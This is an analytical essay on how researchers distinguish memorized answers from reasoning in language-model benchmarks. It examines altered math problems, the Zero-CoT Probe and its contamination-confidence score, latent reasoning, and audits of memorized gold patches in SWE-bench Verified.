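One AIME problem asks for the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025. The answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator in lowest terms, which is 237. Suppose an evaluator replaces 2025 with 1125 and asks for the probability that the least common multiple is *not* 1125. There are 12 divisors and therefore 4,096 subsets, of which 3,392 have a least common multiple of 1125. This gives a probability of 3,392/4,096 = 53/64. The probability that the least common multiple is not 1125 is therefore 11/64, and the correct answer is 11 + 64 = 75. A model that uses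 the practised method and ignores the word "not" will answer 53 + 64 = 117.

| Reason for the error | Expected answer | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model retrieved the old answer | 237 | The working is missing or does not lead to 237 |
| It misapplied a practised method | 117 | The working is sound but answers the usual question |
| The new problem is harder | Various wrong numbers | The model makes similar errors on equally hard problems that have no well-known original |
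| It took the change for a mistake | 237 or 117 | The model mentions a supposed error, or answers correctly when told that the wording is intentional |

The evaluator can tell retrieval from the practised method by both adding "not" and changing 2025 to another number. Adding only "not" would have led both to 237, and the practised method would have given the right answer if only the number had changed.

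The drop in accuracy alone cannot distinguish memorization from other errors. Two models might each solve 90 of 100 original problems and 60 of the altered ones. One gives the old answer to 30 altered problems, while the other gives it to two and makes scattered arithmetic errors on the others it misses. Accuracy drops by 30 points for both, but only the first model shows clear signs of having memorized the answers. The inclusion and exclusion equations also require the count of old answers.

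The memorization score for Knights and Knaves has the same limitation as the drop, because it counts every failure on an altered puzzle the same way. Xie and colleagues' program guarantees that the old solution is wrong, so researchers could also count how often models give it. They would have to allow for coincidence. A two-person puzzle has only three wrong solutions, so a model that chooses among them at random will give the old one a third of the time, compared with one time in 255 for an eight-person puzzle. Real errors are not random, however, and a model that misjudges only Jacob in the altered example will give the old solution by accident. The best comparison would be how often a similar model gives the old solution when it has never trained on the original puzzle.

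A different test is to reword a problem without changing its answer. According to *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), a model that relies on memory should keep giving the old answer when a small edit changes the problem's meaning, and may fail when a paraphrase preserves it, whereas a model that reasons should adapt to the edit and cope with the paraphrase. The prediction about paraphrases is less reliable, because a model can link a question to its answer without having stored the exact wording.

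### When the model reads the change as meaningful

A model can also go wrong by assuming that every detail in a question is there for a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests whether this explains the errors on problems with irrelevant clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released those problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. In one rejected clause, a reviewer had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-pointers as two-pointers, which could well change the total.

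On all 945 clauses, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117 that passed, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost at most 2 percentage points, and none of these drops was statistically significant. GPT-4o had lost more than 30 points in the original study, so the result suggests that much of that drop came from ambiguous clauses.

The filter may have removed difficult questions along with ambiguous ones. Some of the clauses that passed are easy to dismiss, such as a discount for buying more items than the customer wants. A second model judged the same clauses and accepted 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 accepted 12%, and the two agreed only modestly on which to accept. But the drops were not significant with either model's selection.

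The kiwi problem also shows why it matters which answer a model gives. The model reached 185 by subtracting five from figures it had just calculated, so it was not repeating an old answer. It may have subtracted because it tends to turn every number into an operation, or because it interpreted the question as excluding the small kiwis. Telling the model that some details may be irrelevant would help distinguish these explanations.

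### Removing the right answer from a list

Most exam questions outside mathematics have no numbers to change. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, therefore replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. They used MMLU, which is public, and a set of Spanish university entrance questions that had never been public. This table shows accuracy on the English versions of both:

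| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered | Private questions, original | Private questions, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

Across the models, accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU, so a model that started at 80% would typically end at about 34%. On the private questions, it fell by 50%. The larger drop on MMLU fits with contamination, but most of the effect must have another cause, because accuracy fell nearly as much on questions the models were very unlikely to have seen.

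One likely cause is that "none of the others" is usually a wrong option in real exams. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it far less often than the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have been avoiding that option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues regard this as a sign of reliance on memory, but a habit learned from many exams does not show that the model had memorized any particular question. The altered version is also harder, because the model has to reject every other option, whereas before it might have recognized the right one.

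Memory can still help after the substitution, because a model that has memorized the correct answer can choose "none of the others" when that answer is missing from the list. Removing the old answer also means that evaluators cannot detect memorization by checking whether the model chooses it. A version that kept the old answer as an option, but changed the question so that this answer was wrong, would provide better evidence.

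Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Beyond Math*, restricted memory in a different way. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 on six benchmarks about characters in stories. Accuracy held up when prompts encouraged the models to recall only what was relevant to the story, but fell by as much as 45.2% when the researchers limited the models' access to verbatim memory.

Jiang and Ferraro take the fall in accuracy as evidence that the models depended heavily on recalling surface details. This fall is harder to interpret than a wrong answer to a logic puzzle, because understanding a story also requires background knowledge. They point out that the aim with stories is to use memory selectively rather than avoid it. A restriction that removes useful knowledge along with memorized text would lower accuracy even for a model that understood the story well.

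### Whether a learned procedure counts as reasoning

A model that has learned to solve Knights and Knaves puzzles has stored some knowledge, even if it has not stored the answer to the puzzle it is given. Laura Ruis and colleagues looked for the sources of such knowledge by estimating how much each of five million training documents had influenced two models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematics problems (*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2024).

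For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For mathematics problems, the most influential documents rarely contained the answer, and a document that influenced one problem tended to influence others of the same type. Many of these documents showed how to do the calculation, for instance with a formula or code. The models had apparently learned a method from examples and applied it to new numbers. The study covered only simple types of problem, such as finding the slope of a line, and a small sample of the training data, so the answers could have been in documents outside the sample.

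Xie and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion, because training on answers to some puzzles helped the models solve others. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B improved on new puzzles even after training on deliberately wrong solutions. The researchers suggest that it learned from the people whose roles were still correct in each wrong solution. But if they chose the number of wrong roles uniformly at random, from one to all of them, more than half of the roles were wrong on average. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning how to present an answer. GPT-4o mini did not improve when all the solutions were wrong, but it did when no more than half were.

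If reasoning means using steps that would also work on a new problem of the same kind, then applying a learned procedure counts, provided the model can tell when the procedure fits. Using the long method in Luchins's experiment would count as reasoning on the practice problems but not on the one where it gives 42 units. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning more strictly, as a search in which both the next step and when to stop depend on what the earlier steps have found.

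The two definitions can classify the same success differently. Adding up kiwis follows a fixed sequence of steps that a model could have practised thousands of times, so it may qualify only under the looser definition. The worked solutions to Knights and Knaves puzzles would satisfy both. In these solutions, the solver assumes that one person is a knight, works out the consequences, and tries the alternative if they lead to a contradiction. A model that has learned this procedure still has to find the contradictions in each new puzzle.

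It is less clear what the models trained only on answers had learned. Xie and colleagues say the models may have found shortcuts that solve only some puzzles, which would explain why their accuracy on new puzzles stayed below 100%. If such a shortcut happened to solve an altered puzzle, the model would appear to have reasoned. To detect a shortcut, researchers would need puzzles on which it gives a predictable wrong answer, just as Luchins needed a problem that the long method could not solve.

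## Making a model answer without writing out its reasoning

Another way to separate memory from reasoning is to keep the question the same and restrict how the model answers it. A model that has to give its final answer immediately can't write out its working, so a stored answer should help it more. Memory researchers use a similar method with people, making them respond before the slower kind of memory can contribute.

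### Response deadlines in people

In a response-deadline experiment, people study a list of items and then have a fixed time to say whether each test item was on it. *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory* reports that brain recordings link familiarity to a signal 300 to 500 milliseconds after an item appears and recollection to one at 500 to 800 milliseconds. *Recollection-Based Retrieval Is Influenced by Contextual Variation at Encoding* explains that a short deadline, usually about 700 milliseconds, leaves recollection little chance to begin.

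*Functional Specialization of the Medial Temporal Lobes in Human Recognition Memory* compared patients who had brain damage in or near the hippocampus with a control group. Everyone took a recognition memory test twice, with 2,400 milliseconds per answer in the first session and 800 in the second, at least five days later. The researchers assumed that people would rely on familiarity under the short deadline and could also use recollection under the long one.

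If the two processes are independent, the sessions give an estimate of each. Suppose people recognise 60% of the studied items under the short deadline and 80% under the long one. Ignoring guesses, familiarity is 0.60 and recollection is (0.80 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.50.

Errors also change with response time. In *Similar time course of fast familiarity and slow recollection processes*, most of the errors a macaque made when responding fastest were false alarms. Somewhat slower responses had fewer false alarms and a higher d′, as if a slower process were correcting a first impression of familiarity. But *Context familiarity is a third kind of episodic memory* reports that when people judge in their own time whether an item is old, recollection can produce the faster responses. A person may answer promptly when they remember an item clearly and hesitate when it only seems familiar. A quick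 answer is therefore weak evidence of familiarity unless a deadline forced it.

The comparison with language models is imperfect. A deadline mostly prevents people from using recollection, so they rely on familiarity. A model that must answer immediately can't write out its reasoning, but it can still retrieve stored answers, which counts as recollection. Reder and Ritter's arithmetic task is a closer parallel, because participants who chose "retrieve" had too little time to multiply.

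### The Zero-CoT Probe

In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) developed a contamination test called the Zero-CoT Probe. CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace. They expected a model trained on a question, or on a reworded version of it, to link the question's meaning directly to its answer. The model should then do better on that question than on an equally difficult new one when it answers without writing out its reasoning.

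The tester first makes the model answer immediately. If the model's weights are public, the tester can start the model's response with "The final answer is:" and an opening bracket, so that the model has to continue with the answer. Developers of closed models do not always allow this, so the tester instead instructs the model to give only its final answer.

The second step is to build a reference set. OpenAI's o3-mini gave each problem a new setting and new numbers of similar size, but kept the solution method the same. Two other models checked the result, and if either rejected it, o3-mini tried again. In one original problem, Jack has six books in a stack 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, so each book averages 12 × 80/6 = 160 pages. In the new version, Emily has five notebooks in a stack 15 inches high, with 90 pages to the inch, and the answer is 15 × 90/5 = 270. Five students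 checked 200 of the new problems and judged 198 accurate and 187 as difficult as the originals.

The last step is to compare the model's immediate answers on the two sets. Lan and colleagues use four measures:

- the share of answers that are correct
- the share that match the model's own answer after full reasoning, which requires no answer key
- the probability of the first token of the correct answer
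- the geometric mean of the probabilities of all its tokens

For a correct answer made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the last measure is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The two probability measures can reveal memory that is too weak to change the answer. For example, if training raises the probability of the correct answer from 5% to 30%, a wrong answer may still be more probable.

### Turning the gap into a confidence score

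A statistical test then gives a p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if the model did no better on the originals than on the reference set. Lan and colleagues convert the p-value into what they call contamination confidence:

B = 1/(−e × p × ln p) if p is at most 1/e (about 0.37), and B = 1 otherwise

Contamination confidence = B/(B + 1)

B is an upper limit on the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the results are if the model is contaminated than if it is not. For p = 0.05, −e × 0.05 × ln 0.05 is about 0.407, so B is 1/0.407 = 2.46. The confidence score is 2.46/3.46 = 0.71.

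The 71% is an upper limit on the probability that the model is contaminated, because B is the strongest evidence that the p-value could represent. The formula also assumes that contamination was as likely as not before the test. If an evaluator had put the chance at 10%, the odds would rise from 1/9 to at most 2.46/9 = 0.27, which is a probability of 21%.

The score cannot fall below 0.5, even when a model does better on the reference set. A score of 0.5 therefore means the test found no evidence of contamination, not that contamination is as likely as not.

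Lan and colleagues also present the confidence score as a measure of how severe the contamination is, but the gap in accuracy between the originals and the reference set is a better guide, because the score depends heavily on the number of questions. In one of their experiments, a model's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher on the originals whether they used 50, 100 or 1,000 questions, but the confidence scores were 0.58, 0.79 and 1.00 respectively.

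### Models that had trained on the questions

Lan and colleagues first tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B on practice questions from GSM8K and MATH. The developers had said that they used these questions in training. GSM1k, which appeared after both models' training data ended, served as a clean comparison. This table shows how often the models' immediate answers were correct:

| Model | Questions | Originals | Paraphrases | Reference set |
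|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM1k | 23.3% | not tested | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM1k | 16.0% | not tested | 18.3% |

The paraphrases kept the original numbers and answers, while the reference set changed both the wording and the numbers. For Qwen2.5-Math on MATH, changing the wording lowered accuracy by 6 points, and changing the numbers as well lowered it by another 12. About two-thirds of the 18-point gap between the original questions and the reference set therefore remained after paraphrasing, which suggests that the model had linked many questions to their answers regardless of wording. Paraphrasing weakened the signal much more in tests that ask a model to complete the question's text.

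The same rewriting process produced no significant gap on GSM1k. If it had made problems harder to solve without written reasoning, accuracy should have fallen there too. But this control covers only school arithmetic, and MATH contains much harder problems.

In a harder control experiment, Lan and colleagues split Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, in half. They trained Qwen2.5-Math on six paraphrases of each problem in one half, with worked solutions, and then rewarded it for correct answers. Its accuracy rose on the original problems in that half but stayed about the same on the other half. The Zero-CoT Probe gave confidence scores close to 1 for the trained half and between 0.55 and 0.64 for the other. An experiment with Qwen3-8B on questions about science, business and finance gave similar results.

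A developer might try to defeat the test by also training on versions with different numbers. Lan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three paraphrases and three renumbered versions of each question. It still answered 39.2% of the originals correctly when answering immediately, compared with 28.6% of the reference set. If such training made a model equally good at both sets, they would consider this a real improvement in ability, and the test would rightly find no contamination.

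### Memory that did not raise the ordinary score

The gap disappeared when Lan and colleagues let Qwen2.5-Math reason in full on the GSM8K practice questions. The model solved 95.8% of the originals, 94.6% of the paraphrases and 96.2% of the reference set. Memorizing some of the answers had not measurably raised its ordinary score.

In the equations adapted from Jacoby's, memory adds M(1 − C) to a score, where M is the chance of retrieving a memorized answer and C is the chance of succeeding without one. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math answered 42.3% of the GSM8K paraphrases and 33.2% of the reference set correctly. Using the reference score as C gives M = (0.423 − 0.332)/(1 − 0.332) = 0.14.

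With full reasoning, the model already solves 96.2% of the new problems, so memory would add only 0.14 × 3.8 = 0.5 percentage points. That is two or three questions out of 500, too few to detect in this comparison. On a test where reasoning solves 24% of the problems, the same amount of memory would add more than 10 points. This fits the Omni-MATH experiment, where the model started with low accuracy and training on the questions raised it.

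Evidence that a model has memorized part of a benchmark therefore doesn't by itself show that its score is inflated. Lan and colleagues describe reasoning as masking the memorization, which makes it harder to tell what was in the training data. The score of about 96% was still a roughly accurate measure of how well the model solves such problems, at least new ones that need the same steps. Practice on the original problems may have helped with the new ones too.

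The result comes from one model on an easy benchmark. Lan and colleagues did not report the same comparison for MATH, where the model had memorized more answers and probably had more room to improve. They cite the equal scores as evidence that the reference set is as difficult as the originals, but a model that solves nearly everything would score about the same on two sets of somewhat different difficulty. The GSM1k control is better evidence of equal difficulty because the models in it had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

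### Test questions and commercial models

The largest gaps came from practice questions, which developers had deliberately used in training. In an appendix, Lan and colleagues applied the probe to the actual test questions of GSM8K and to MATH-500, including with two commercial models from OpenAI. These are the shares of correct immediate answers:

| Model | GSM8K originals | GSM8K reference set | MATH-500 originals | MATH-500 reference set |
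|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 29.7% | 28.1% | 34.0% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3 | 27.8% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o | 55.7% | 53.0% | 38.0% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.9% | 53.7% | 39.6% | 37.6% |

None of these gaps is much above 5 points, whereas Qwen2.5-Math had an 18-point gap on the MATH practice questions. Lan and colleagues flagged GPT-4o as contaminated on both benchmarks, with confidence scores of 0.86 on GSM8K and 0.98 on MATH-500. GPT-5.1's confidence scores were about 0.55 on both. Lan and colleagues say they have no independent evidence to explain the difference, and they make no claim about what GPT-5.1 was trained on.

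A low score based on accuracy is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. For Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, accuracy gave a confidence score of only 0.52, yet Wu and colleagues found that a closely related model could complete more than half of those questions word for word. The probability measures did detect a difference, with a confidence score above 0.998. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.33 on the original questions and 0.26 on the reference set. Lan and colleagues could not use these measures with the GPT models, so the probe may also have missed contamination in GPT-5.1.

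The GPT models also had to follow an instruction not to reason, and mostly did. Both gave only an answer for every GSM8K question. On MATH-500, GPT-4o did so for 94.2% of the originals and 92.8% of the reference set, and GPT-5.1 for about 99% of each. GPT-4o's average response shrank from about 2,000 characters to 18. GPT-4o wrote out some reasoning slightly more often on the reference set, which would tend to narrow the gap between the two sets rather than create it. Lan and colleagues warn that such instructions may work less well as developers train models more heavily to reason step by step.

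### Computing an answer without writing it down

A model that gives the right answer immediately may have computed it internally, which researchers call latent reasoning. Lan and colleagues use the reference set to account for this, because a model that can solve the original problem internally should usually be able to solve the new version too. The comparison depends on the two versions being equally difficult without written working. A slightly awkward multiplication that makes little difference when a model can write out the steps could matter much more when it cannot.

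Models have become much better at latent reasoning. In *Think Fast* (2026), Gould, Ward and colleagues gave models more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks and allowed no written reasoning. They measured each model's time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. Their median forecast was that the time horizon would exceed 7 minutes by 2028. A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably had a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes in 2026.

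Memorized answers could account for some of these results. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that the benchmarks include some factual recall questions, but considers the overall figure a good, if imperfect, measure of reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* uses new questions that require several facts in sequence, written because contamination was at first suspected. One requires a model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number.

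Astra answered this question correctly in all 20 attempts, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 30% of them. The author then replaced "Belgrade" with descriptions that took more steps to work out:

| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
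| As above, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The answer was the same each time, so a model that had memorized the answer to this kind of question would have no obvious reason to do worse as the description grew longer. The decline suggests that Astra was working through the steps internally and sometimes failed along the way. OpenAI's system reported that neither model used hidden reasoning tokens. The author tested only a few questions, chosen informally, so the results show that latent reasoning occurs but not how common it is.

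Better latent reasoning would make the Zero-CoT Probe less sensitive, for the same reason that written reasoning did. Qwen2.5-Math's results on MATH showed a gap of 18 points, which implies an M of (0.493 − 0.313)/(1 − 0.313) = 0.26. If the model could solve 98% of the new problems without writing out its reasoning, the same amount of memory would produce a gap of half a point. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in the follow-up study, so testers would need harder questions for a model like Astra.

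A model might also reach a right answer through a rough impression of the answer. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan* (Xu et al., 2026) found signs of the final answer early in models' reasoning, but describes them as a "pattern-matching gist" rather than a precise plan. Rough impressions should help about equally with original and renumbered problems, so the reference set accounts for them too.

A model may not be using a value that researchers can detect inside it. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed* (2026), a classifier could identify an intermediate result from a model's internal activity with 64% accuracy before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers then replaced that activity with activity from a different problem. In all 40 cases they checked, the model still wrote the same intermediate result, apparently because it computed the result from the equation as it wrote. A model that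 has to answer immediately cannot work out the result in writing, so it must find the result internally or take a shortcut.

### An attempt to separate latent reasoning from memory

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* examined both explanations in models based on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. The researchers used 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages, cut off the models' reasoning traces at different points and asked for an answer. With no trace, the models' first answers were right about a fifth of the time in languages such as English, French and Chinese. On AIME problems, the models rarely found the answer before writing it in the trace.

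Latent reasoning could explain the difference between the benchmarks, because AIME problems require more steps. Memorization could also explain it, because GSM8K had been public for years longer than the 2024 and 2025 AIME questions in the study.

To distinguish the two, the researchers selected GSM8K problems that a model had solved without a trace in at least one of ten attempts. They then changed one number in each problem, usually by 1 or 2, and counted how often the model gave the old answer. They also paraphrased the problems without changing the answers. These are the results for the largest model, which has 32 billion weights, in English:

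| Measure | Without a trace | With a new trace |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the old answer after a number changed | 32% | 20% |
| Gave the correct answer after paraphrasing | 81% | 99% |

The researchers conclude that the models had memorized some answers but mostly recomputed them. The 32% figure probably overstates memorization. The old answer was still correct for about 10% of the edited problems, according to a check with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A small change to a number also tends to leave the new answer close to the old one, so a model that calculates roughly could give the old answer by accident, especially over ten attempts.

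However, the other 68% are not necessarily evidence of reasoning, because the researchers did not report whether the new answers were correct. A model that had memorized the original answer might fail to retrieve it after the change and guess a wrong number. Good performance on paraphrases does not rule out memorization either, since Lan and colleagues' contaminated models also did much better on paraphrases than on renumbered problems.

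Scoring the answers to the edited problems would help show whether the model had relied on memory. If it immediately gave the correct new answer to most of them, it could not have recalled those answers from the original problems. If it gave scattered wrong numbers instead, its earlier success would look more like memory or luck, since a problem needed only one correct answer in ten attempts to enter the study.

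## SWE-bench Verified: a coding test whose solutions models had seen

Mathematics and multiple-choice benchmarks have short answers, such as a number or a letter. In a coding benchmark, the answer is a change to a program, which may run to many lines and include names and comments that the original programmer could have written differently. An exact match with the original change is therefore better evidence of memory than a matching number. AI companies widely used the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified to measure progress. OpenAI, which had published the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

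### From bug report to hidden tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source projects written in Python. For each task, someone had reported a problem on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a programmer had submitted a fix, known as a pull request, which the project accepted.

The model receives the text of the report and a copy of the project's code from before the fix, then writes its own set of changes, or patch. It never sees the original fix, which researchers call the gold patch, or the tests that will grade its work. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. Others pass on the old code and check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The patch has to pass all of them, but it doesn't have to resemble the gold patch.

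Many of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers for each task. It kept 500 and published them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. The reports, gold patches and tests are public. A model trained on code from GitHub could also learn a fix from a project's release notes or from any later version of its code.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

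OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this slow progress was due to the models' limits or to flaws in the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82.

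In 49 of these, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. In one task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the gold patch had introduced but the description did not mention. A correct fix that used any other name would fail.

In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, SymPy, a mathematics library, has a function that finds values of x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the bug report, the function overlooked x = 0 when a was a multiple of p. The original programmer had fixed this along with two other problems, and the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the reported problem but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other flaws.

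The audit covered only tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 tasks. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, so if no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%.

### Knowing what the description left out

Flawed tasks like these help detect memorization because the missing details, like the hidden wrong options in a multiple-choice question, are hard to work out from knowledge of the subject. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

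One of these tasks came from Django, a set of tools for building websites. The tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which was not explicitly specified in the task description. GPT-5.2's reasoning trace included the parameter's name and a note that it was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django's developers introduced it in version 4.1, so the model had recalled a detail from a later version that was not in the code it received.

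GPT-5.2 could have learned about `edit_only` from Django's release notes, so this doesn't show that it had seen the benchmark or the gold patch. That knowledge would be useful to someone building a website, but it still counts as contamination by Angulo and colleagues' definition if the score is meant to show that a model can fix an unfamiliar bug from a description and the existing code.

A model can also pass a flawed task by guessing correctly. The Pylint tests import `get_annotation` together with the function `get_visibility`, so a model that follows the project's naming habits might choose the right name. OpenAI accepts that some models could guess it.

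Later scores show that the flawed tasks could be solved in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a score of 96.0% in July, which means the model failed about 20 tasks. Even if all of those were among the 82 flawed tasks, it must have solved about 62 of them. Either the engineers underestimated how much a strong model can infer, or the model had information that the tasks did not include. The score alone does not show which explanation is correct.

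### Asking models to recite the fixes

OpenAI then tested for memorization more directly. For every task, GPT-5 questioned three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details, and could change its approach after each response or write the opening words of the other model's response.

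A judge model rated how much task-specific information each response added. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI's researchers reviewed the published examples themselves.

In memory research this is cued recall, in which people receive a hint and have to produce the item that goes with it. A correct response is good evidence of memory only if the hint would not have been enough to work it out. The hints in OpenAI's three examples differed a great deal:

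| Model | What GPT-5 supplied | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | The task's ID | The gold patch, with the right file and line numbers |
| GPT-5.2 | The ID and most of the description's title | The right file and method, and the added condition in a different position |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The ID and a summary of the change | The right file and method, and the code and comment that the fix removed |

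Gemini's response is the best evidence that models had seen the solutions. The task concerned a Django rule that wrongly accepted usernames ending in a line break, and the fix replaced `$` with `\Z` in two places. The task ID contains only the project's name and the pull request number, so Gemini could not have worked out the fix from it, let alone the line numbers. Gemini may have linked the number to the pull request on GitHub rather than to the benchmark, but either way it had seen the solution.

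GPT-5.2's hint was that Django "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", meaning when there is no username. Someone who knows Django could guess that this refers to the login method, which should stop early. GPT-5.2 also added a check for a missing password, as the gold patch does. The hint did not mention passwords, but this check is a natural precaution.

OpenAI describes this response as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the new lines in the wrong place. Django lets a website identify users by another field, such as an email address, and the method looks for that field if the username is missing. The gold patch checks for a missing username after this step. GPT-5.2 put the check before it, which would reject people who log in with another field. GPT-5.2 appears to have memorized part of the patch and inferred the rest.

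Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced four lines of code and the comment above them word for word from the astronomy library Astropy. This is clear evidence of memory, but the lines were in Astropy before the fix, which deleted them, so Claude could have learned them from any earlier copy of the library. Remembering them would also give it little advantage on the benchmark, which provides the old code anyway. The useful information was that these lines had to be deleted, and GPT-5's summary had already largely revealed that.

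### A control with unseen tasks

OpenAI could have measured how much the hints contributed by running the same procedure on bugs fixed after the models' training ended. Any apparent recall of those fixes would have to come from the hints, knowledge of the project or a lenient judge. The rate of apparent recall would be a false-alarm rate, like the one measured with new sentences in a recognition test.

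Suppose GPT-5 obtained a "strong" response on 60 of 100 old tasks and 15 of 100 new ones. If inference alone succeeds equally often on both, the share of old tasks that the tested model remembers is (0.60 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15) = 53%. If GPT-5 instead obtained strong responses on 55 of the new tasks, the share would be 11%. New tasks from the same projects would also show whether models recite old code as readily when they can't have seen the fix. The Claude example suggests they might.

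OpenAI did run the procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with a similar format. It found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. The procedure therefore doesn't produce striking results on every benchmark. But fixes in SWE-bench Pro are longer and often change several files, so a model that had seen one would be less likely to reproduce it in full.

OpenAI reports that all three models recalled details of some tasks, but it does not give the number for each model. It had up to 15 responses from each model on each of 500 tasks, so it could choose its examples from as many as 22,500 responses. The examples show that models had seen some of the fixes, but not how many.

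### Whether seeing the fixes raised the scores

A model can remember a problem without being able to solve it. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen could complete the text of AIME questions that it then got wrong. OpenAI nevertheless concludes that models are more likely to succeed on problems they have seen, because they have information they need to pass the underspecified tests. Its published evidence consists of the 31 unlikely successes and the trace that mentions `edit_only`, and includes no comparison between scores on tasks a model could recall and scores on tasks it couldn't.

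Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway. Short fixes are easier to reproduce from memory and easier to write, so a model might do better on the tasks it recalls even if recall doesn't help it. Training two copies of a model, one with the fixes and one without, would give better evidence. A reference set or altered tasks would also help.

Even so, there is good reason to expect memory to help on flawed tasks. The equations adapted from Jacoby's give a rough idea of how much. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of retrieving the solution to any task, and without retrieval would solve 10% of the 82 flawed tasks and 95% of the other 418. Memory would then add about 22 successes on the flawed tasks and 6 on the others. These 28 successes would raise the score by 5.7 percentage points, with most of the gain coming from the flawed tasks, whose tests require something the description leaves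 out.

The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score rose over the previous six months, so memorized solutions could explain that rise. OpenAI does not say how many of these tasks earlier models had also solved, or how many GPT-5.2 solved from memory. Its claim that gains increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark is therefore plausible but unproven. The flawed tests were reason enough on their own to stop using the benchmark.

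### Anthropic's check on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic still reported SWE-bench Verified scores in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, but it tried to estimate how much memorization had affected them. It did the same for SWE-bench Pro and for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages.

Anthropic had filtered its training data but still found signs of memorization on all three benchmarks. In one case, the model built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the gold patch and reproduced the patch's exact helper functions.

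A Claude model compared every patch with the gold patch and gave a probability, from 0 to 1, that the solution was memorized. It looked for distinctive comments and for code that matched exactly even though the problem could be solved in other ways. Anthropic told it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program looked for long stretches of identical comments.

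If either check flagged any attempt by any of the models, Anthropic treated the whole problem as possibly memorized. It then removed the flagged problems and scored every model again. Because any single cut-off for the probability would be arbitrary, it repeated this at every possible cut-off. These are the scores before any problems were removed:

| Benchmark | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Lead in percentage points |
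|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 |
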